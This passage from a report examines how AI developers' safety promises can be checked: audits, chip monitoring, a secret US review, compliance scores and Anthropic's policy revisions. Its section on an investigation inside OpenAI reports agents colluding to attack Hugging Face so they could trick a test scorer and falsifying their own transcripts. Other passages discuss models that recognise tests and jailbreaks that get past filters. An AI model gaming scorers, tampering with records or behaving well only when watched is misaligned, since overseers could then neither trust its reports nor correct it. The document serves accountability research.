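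The condition at the start of this section also assumes that the cheater knows it is cheating. The Soviet Union knew that it was making anthrax, but an AI company may mistakenly believe that its safeguards work or that its model is below a capability threshold. No penalty can deter a breach that the company doesn't know about, so inspectors would have to test the safeguards as well as look for concealment.

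## Checking AI developers: what can be observed and who does the checking

How much an inspector could find out about an AI company depends on what the company promised. Anyone can check whether it has put a safety framework online, but there is no way to check today whether it will pause next year.

| Promise | Evidence needed | Who holds it | What can mislead the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | The document | Everyone | Redactions; a policy that staff don't follow |
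| Test models before release | The model and its test results | The company | A model that cheats or recognises the test; a released version that differs from the tested one |
| Protect models against theft | Access logs; attempts to break in | The company | Thefts that left no trace; changes after the inspection |
| Disclose internal use | Records of which models ran, and on which chips | The company | Undeclared chips; incomplete or false logs |
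| Pause in future | None exists yet | Nobody | Sincere intentions that later change |

Outsiders can check tests before release, but only with the company's help. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with fairly generous access. OpenAI provided the final model, a version with its usual restrictions removed, and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text METR published.

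METR estimated how long a software task the model could handle, measured in the time a skilled person would need. eWeek (2026) reported an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. If OpenAI had promised extra safeguards for any model that could handle 100-hour tasks, even an honest company and a competent tester could not have said whether the promise applied unless the promise specified how to score cheating.

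A model may also recognise when it is being tested. If it behaves well only then, it will pass, and the tester will learn little about how it behaves in ordinary use. Reading the chain of thought helps somewhat, because it may mention the test, but it may also leave out some of what affects the model's answer.

Theft protection and internal use are harder to check because outsiders may not know what to ask about. A company could protect its model weights badly for years before anyone noticed. Internal use matters because a model can do harm before it is released, or without ever being released. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never intended for production. A promise to test models before release would not have covered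 that model.

An inspector can check in advance only whether a company has prepared to keep a pause commitment, such as whether a named person has the authority to stop a training run and whether the company has ever rehearsed stopping one. Once the company says it has paused, an inspector can check whether training really stopped, but only with information about what the company's chips are doing.

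### How far an audit can go today

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine whole companies, since a test of one model can't reveal whether executives ignore test results or staff use a more dangerous model internally. The auditors would interview staff and see records of training, computing power and safety decisions. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

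Audits differ greatly in how much they rely on the company's word, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is the best current practice, in which the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mostly comment on one system. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

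So a company determined to deceive its auditor could probably still succeed. But an audit at the lower levels can find honest mistakes, such as a safeguard that the company wrongly believes is working.

Audit findings also go out of date quickly. If an auditor confirms on 1 March that a filter blocks 99% of a set of dangerous requests, and the company updates the model on 8 March, the result may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors specify the conditions under which each finding is valid, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also propose combining occasional deep audits with automated monitoring and with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

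Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But the paper also proposes a body to supervise auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones.

### Watching the chips

An auditor may never hear about a secret training run, but training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, which is hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how rival states could use this to check each other. A government could check companies at home in much the same way.

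Inspectors would need to confirm that the chips did the work the developer declared, and that no chips in known or hidden data centres did undeclared work. In a simplified example, suppose power meters suggest that the chips in a data centre did 100 units of work in a month, but the developer declares only 85. If inspectors rerun random parts of the declared work on computers they trust and get the same results, the 85 units are probably genuine. The developer still has to explain the other 15.

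Baker and colleagues describe six methods, or "layers":

| Method | How it works | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep logs of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common; using them for verification needs research |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
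| Sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to estimate total work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Fairly simple, with precedents |
| Intelligence work | Agencies gather evidence from people, networks and signals | Has precedents; hard for third parties to verify |

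The methods are largely independent, so combining several weak ones can make a violation much more likely to be exposed. If whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 66% chance. But a company could weaken all three at once by telling only a few loyal people about the violation. If the three methods always failed together, the combined chance would stay at 30%. A tamper-proof power meter would add more than a second round of interviews, because its readings don't depend on anyone's loyalty.

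The hardware methods could also ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that has made arms control rare. A device could report only whether a developer's actual work matches what it declared, without revealing the code or the model. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around these methods until research progresses substantially. Companies could speed up that research by promising to host trials of the equipment, and outsiders could easily check whether they kept the promise.

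Monitoring chips does not help check every promise. For example, copying stolen model weights takes very little computing power, and the proposal deliberately excludes small-scale work. Inspectors could also confirm that everyone obeys a limit on training without knowing whether the limit makes anyone safer.

### A government review with secret rules

Governments can demand much more access than private auditors can. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified way of testing models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a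 "covered frontier model" and design a framework for developers. Under the framework, developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release.

The framework met its deadline of 1 August, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

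Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass the government's cyber tests if it published them, and attackers might learn something too. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret methods of assessment. For encryption, the government published the key length at which the rules applied. It could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger an AI review, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

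The review may bind companies more tightly than the word "voluntary" suggests. While the agencies were still drafting the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. The government therefore has a sanction, which the White House accord lacks, but a company can't easily predict what would trigger it.

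Outsiders have little chance of learning what the reviewers find. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses models for the government, to stop publishing its assessments. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the review has already stopped something dangerous or approves everything.

Even a strict review would have large gaps. The order requires tests of cyber capabilities, but not of biological weapons capabilities. A review before release would also probably have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

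### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of that attack is the best public example of what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with the raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

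OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on a test of hacking skills. But about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outsiders could therefore explain it only after it was over.

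The visit was planned for two days. During the first two stays, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search, some of which were also in the first set. The team then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. METR concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors could do similar checks elsewhere by comparing two sets of records that should match. This would not expose a company that had removed the same agents from both sets, although METR saw no sign of this.

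The records were not fully reliable, because the agents had tampered with them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Arms inspectors also have to worry about falsified records, but only from people, not from the weapons they inspect.

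The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR found no evidence that the model lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Using a model from another company would be an obvious precaution, though that model would have its own biases.

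OpenAI and the investigators had agreed in advance on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. An auditor checking whether OpenAI kept its safety promises would need answers on these three excluded topics. The investigators also could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems or query the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

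OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. One commenter on the LessWrong version argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That goes a bit far, since the report contains plenty that is embarrassing to OpenAI. But METR acknowledged that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced its editing and redaction decisions.

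METR took no payment for this work, but even an unpaid auditor has a reason to soften its criticism if it needs the company's permission to return. METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With a complete log, someone other than the company could choose which incidents to investigate.

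### What changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much an auditor's incentives matter. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits to the state regulator, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

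- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Other plants reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than a proper audit cost.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

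Under the old rules, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

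The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The drop was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but they think the changes support each other. A higher fee wouldn't stop a plant from bribing an auditor whose work nobody checked, and checks would be weaker if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

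Under the old system, nearly three in ten readings were false despite many formal safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm for false reports.

### The auditors promised in the accord

The signatories of the White House accord are hiring their auditors under rules similar to Gujarat's old ones, but without the certificates or limits on repeat business. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design its controls.

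Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain if the accord required accredited assessors. Her criticism is still correct, but her remedies mostly concern qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work. Experience in Gujarat suggests that qualifications and formal safeguards achieve little while a company being audited can choose a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues go further. They propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for auditors, and a search for other ways to pay auditors.

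A closer copy of the experiment would have the six companies pay into a common fund and an outside body, such as the government's AI task force, assign the auditors. Stan reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force. The assignment would need to guarantee auditors access as well as payment, or they would have the same reason to be polite that METR had. Random assignment would offer less protection than in Gujarat because, with only six companies and few organisations able to do the work, every auditor would soon be assigned the same companies again.

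Repeat checks would have to cover individual tests instead of whole audits. Repeating a random 20% of six yearly audits would leave most companies unchecked in any given year. But repeating a random sample of individual tests would probably catch an auditor who falsified ten results, just as inspectors can catch ten secret nuclear tests more easily than one.

Pollution is easier to check than AI, however, because two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, while two honest evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol could have reported 11 hours and 270 hours. Paying evaluators to agree might only encourage them to choose the conventional answer. Rechecking would work better for plain facts, such as whether a filter was on, which version the company tested and how many employees could copy the weights.

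Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. More truthful reports would give the directors better information, but they could still do nothing, and the public might never find out.

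## What signatories have done with their promises

Until independent auditors report, outsiders have to judge the companies' promises mostly from what the companies publish. Wang and colleagues did this for the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House. They scored sixteen companies, the original fifteen signatories plus Apple, which joined in July 2024, using evidence up to the end of that year.

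The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the text. The promise to red-team models, for example, became three indicators: whether a company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests cover every risk the text lists, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two of them scored every company separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

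The two scorers at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, compared with about 240 expected if both had scored by coin toss. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments, so it is also a rough measure of how vague the promises were.

The average score was 52% in the paper's summary and 53% in its detailed scores. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

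| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the summary by Wang and colleagues gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, while the detailed scores give Palantir, a data-analysis company, full marks. That raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Either figure is the worst result, and this safeguard matters a lot for catastrophic risk because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its other safeguards.

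### What a zero means, and what a point means

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The signatories agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and describing their defences in detail would help thieves. Meta scored zero on protecting weights, but it may guard its unreleased models well without saying so. The promise may also hardly apply to some companies that scored zero, because several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators from public documents, so the others could probably disclose more.

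Companies' scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full points for marking AI-generated content, many of them because they make no audio or image models. The seven that do make such models averaged 84%. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same US government consortium.

Google, Microsoft and Meta each got a point for including AI in their bug bounties. But in mid-2024 their bounties excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted there, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly.

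The overall average is the wrong figure for judging catastrophic risk because it counts watermarking alongside protection against theft and gives Adobe the same weight as OpenAI. On the six indicators for red-teaming and protecting model weights, the sixteen companies earned 28 of 96 possible points, or 29%. But OpenAI and Anthropic earned five out of six each, Google and Microsoft three each, and Meta and Amazon two each. The low average is therefore a poor guide to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were among the companies most likely to build a dangerous model.

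None of this shows what the companies would have done without the promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 43%. The earlier promise may have made the first group more careful, but it is at least as likely that the careful companies signed first, as Wang and colleagues suspect. Governments that were already lifting payment restrictions accepted the IMF's Article VIII in much the same way. Scores for the same companies as of June 2023, or for xAI, which never signed, would have helped.

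### Who published a safety framework

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. The deadline for publishing was the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025.

By late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failures and notes that they include every Chinese signatory. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, according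 to the Future of Life Institute.

Some of the twelve were late or published little of substance. xAI met the deadline with a draft consisting largely of placeholders and published a fuller version six months later. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories that February on how well they had kept their promises. It judged that ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment and gave six of those ten an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

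A 40% failure rate is high for a promise that a company could keep by writing a document. It is less worrying for catastrophic risk than it sounds, because most of the eight companies that failed were well behind the leading developers, and the large American signatories building frontier models all eventually published something. Z.ai is probably the most important company that didn't publish.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework. At the time, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

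### Three disputed releases

Outsiders can sometimes compare a release with the framework that was supposed to govern it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases that the Midas Project has collected.

xAI's August 2025 framework contained an unusually clear limit. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when pressed, xAI would not deploy it. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. The objection seems right, though it is hard to say how much a MASK score reveals about the risk of losing control of a model.

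In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet that standard. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It says it has no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both think the wording is clear.

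The Google case comes closest to a release without the promised safety report. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released a version of its Deep Think mode without publishing a new evaluation, although the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that its further evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

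All three companies argued that the promise didn't cover the case, and no independent party could rule on the dispute before the release. Precise wording made xAI's conduct much easier to criticise, because 71.9 is clearly more than 50, but xAI could still dispute which models the number applied to. A watchdog looking for violations will find the worst cases, so we can't use these three to estimate how often companies follow their frameworks. Gallagher doesn't report any harm from the releases.

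### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' general conduct as well as specific promises. The fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Reviewers from a panel of seven then graded the areas they knew best, using absolute standards but weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The final grades are averages.

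| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | D- | F |

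"Existential safety" here means preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. It is the area closest to catastrophic risk, and every company received its lowest grade, or tied for its lowest, in it. The small changes since December are harder to interpret because the institute added indicators on military use and harmful incidents.

Neither the index nor the White House study can assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Both also rely on what companies do report being true, which is a lot to assume. For instance, the index lists Meta as having put most of its framework into practice and OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress, yet the panel graded Meta's framework lower than either of theirs.

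The survey produced some useful admissions. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, and that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally. Only five of the nine companies had published a framework, and these were four of them. Anthropic had moved from committing to pause towards considering a pause, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI had added the clause that loosens its requirements when a rival is careless. The panel judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had retreated from its own.

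A simple compliance rate would not capture any of this, because a company that rewrites a pause commitment before it applies never breaks it. It is less clear whether the companies broke their Seoul promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models. That promise makes no exception for what rivals do, but the same text lets companies revise their approaches.

The Future of Life Institute is critical of self-regulation. In July 2025 its president, Max Tegmark, said in the institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that binding standards were the only solution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several members of the panel share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's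 demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks don't go that far, since even OpenAI's clause doesn't allow a meaningful increase in overall risk.

Some of the indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute or agreeing with its views, such as by answering its survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. This is a fair point about some safeguards, but it hardly explains why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

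None of this makes the finding about pause commitments wrong, and anyone can check that finding by comparing the old and new versions of the policies. The letter grades depend much more on the panel's judgement.

### Are cheap promises kept more often?

A cynic would expect companies to keep promises that are easy to keep, visible or good for business, and to neglect the rest. The White House scores make it hard to test whether visibility matters, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so any work that left none scored zero.

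The promises about public reporting avoid this problem, since keeping any of them means publishing something. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Fifteen listed inappropriate uses, which takes little effort and may help the company if a customer misuses the model. Only seven reported on risks to society, and only five published safety evaluations, which take work and may embarrass the company. Because the promises were equally visible, the differences in reporting are more likely due to the effort involved and whether publishing would help or hurt the company.

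There is a similar gap in information sharing. All sixteen companies had joined a forum, but only seven belonged to one that exchanges information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. Some companies may be sharing information without disclosing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since said that its members have exchanged information on threats and vulnerabilities, but it did not say which members or what kinds of incidents.

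Other results don't fit the cynic's view. Bug bounties are visible, fairly cheap and useful to the company that runs them, yet half the companies scored zero on that commitment. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, though doing so ought to be good publicity. Cost also can't explain why eight Seoul signatories failed to publish a proper framework. But OpenAI and Anthropic both got the point for red-teaming against every risk on the White House list, which is expensive.

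Company size and public attention may explain the scores as much as how burdensome the promises were. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large or leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other ten companies. They have more staff to carry out promises and more journalists watching them. The cynic's view fits these six companies better, because they published their frameworks but four of them then weakened the pause commitments, which would have been the most burdensome to keep. This is still weak evidence, because anyone who sorts promises into easy and burdensome after seeing the scores can easily find the expected pattern.

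Even a good record of compliance would not show whether the frameworks make anyone safer. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report* concludes that their effectiveness is uncertain. Companies have fulfilled their commitments unevenly, few outsiders have checked compliance, and no standard audit makes the results comparable. Researchers therefore don't know how often companies follow their frameworks, and know even less about how much risk remains when they comply.

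## How a promise changes decisions inside a company: Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Compliance scores can't show what a company's managers would have decided without a promise, but insiders sometimes describe how a promise affected their work. The fullest account is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which describes what Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did inside the company. Anthropic has published every version of the policy since September 2023. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the revision that dropped the company's pause commitment. He is therefore defending his own decision, though he also admits several failures.

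### A safeguard as a condition of release

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and the stricter ASL-3 would apply once a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons. The pause commitment applied if the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready by then.

Anthropic calls the intended effect a "forcing function", meaning that people who want to release a model have a reason to finish the safeguards first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release is worth $10 million a day and missing filters would delay it by 30 days. The delay would cost $300 million, so spending $100 million to have the filters ready makes sense. But if staff see only a 20% chance that executives would hold the model back, the expected loss is $60 million, and the filters no longer look worth the money.

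Karnofsky thinks most of the policy's force came from leaders publicly backing its goals. Everyone in the company then knew that missing a goal would be embarrassing, and people objected to decisions that endangered it. This works even if nobody believes the company would pause, and Karnofsky says pausing was never a core goal of these policies. If he is right, Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause and keep most of the policy's benefit.

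### The filters of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its main new ASL-3 safeguard, a set of classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so. Other teams had to build the classifiers into products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners who offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the classifiers too. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared goal, only some teams would have made this work a priority, and the protection would have been weak.

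Writing the safeguards down also helped. Anthropic published a report on how it met the standard, and when someone later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next update. Having to explain a change is a small deterrent, but it applies to every change and doesn't depend on anyone threatening to stop a release.

The best-known figures on how well the filters work come from Anthropic's own paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, an early version of the filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, somebody who made 50 would have an 89% chance of at least one success. But one answer is rarely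 enough to build a weapon, and a company can ban users who keep trying.

Anthropic's promise led it to build chemical and biological classifiers, but did not ensure that they covered everything they were supposed to. In August 2026 the company disclosed a gap in the classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the past risk as a result, though only to a level it still called low. No outsider caught the gap either, and it became public only because the company reported it.

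The policy's effect on information security was more mixed. Karnofsky says it led Anthropic to build up its security staff and tools faster, and to limit how quickly data can leave its network, which makes it harder to copy a large model. But he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew effort away from many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. He is also unsure whether the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort.

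Outsiders can check only parts of this account:

| What Anthropic or Karnofsky reports | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|
| The policy led the company to build better filters | Anthropic described the planned filters in October 2024, seven months before activating them; only insiders can speak to the motive |
| The filters are hard to get past | Outside hackers have attacked them for rewards, but Anthropic decides what to publish about the results |
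| The policy improved protection of model weights | Very little, beyond the published standard |
| Other companies followed Anthropic's example | Eleven have adopted similar frameworks, but governments also asked for them at Seoul |

The last claim is plausible for the early adopters, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks before the Seoul deadline. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes recruitment as one way such practices spread. When new recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This would work for a promise recruits can see, but much less well for a safeguard they never hear about.

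### Nine versions in three years

The policy changed as the company got closer to its thresholds:

| Version | Date | Main change for the purposes of this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Makes safeguards a condition of training and release |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between rounds of tests instead of three; broadens the escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
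| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and public goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; notes that Anthropic may still pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews |
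| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; lets fewer employees see unredacted Risk Reports |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

Several of these changes came just as a requirement was about to become burdensome. Anthropic dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the same month that it had to meet the standard. It argued, reasonably, that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than through a stolen model. Karnofsky adds that protection against technically skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be right, but the episode still shows that a company can meet a deadline by narrowing the requirement.

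The testing schedule has a similar history. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic disclosed these lapses, which few companies do, and judged that they posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests, arguing that rushed tests were worse than less frequent ones.

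On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than it would like. In a more serious change two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold, along with the duty to make a positive case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. However, Anthropic had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6, even though it thought the model was below the threshold.

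### The escape clause

The pause commitment always had an exception. In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 broadened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. OpenAI adopted a clause much like this one in 2025. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

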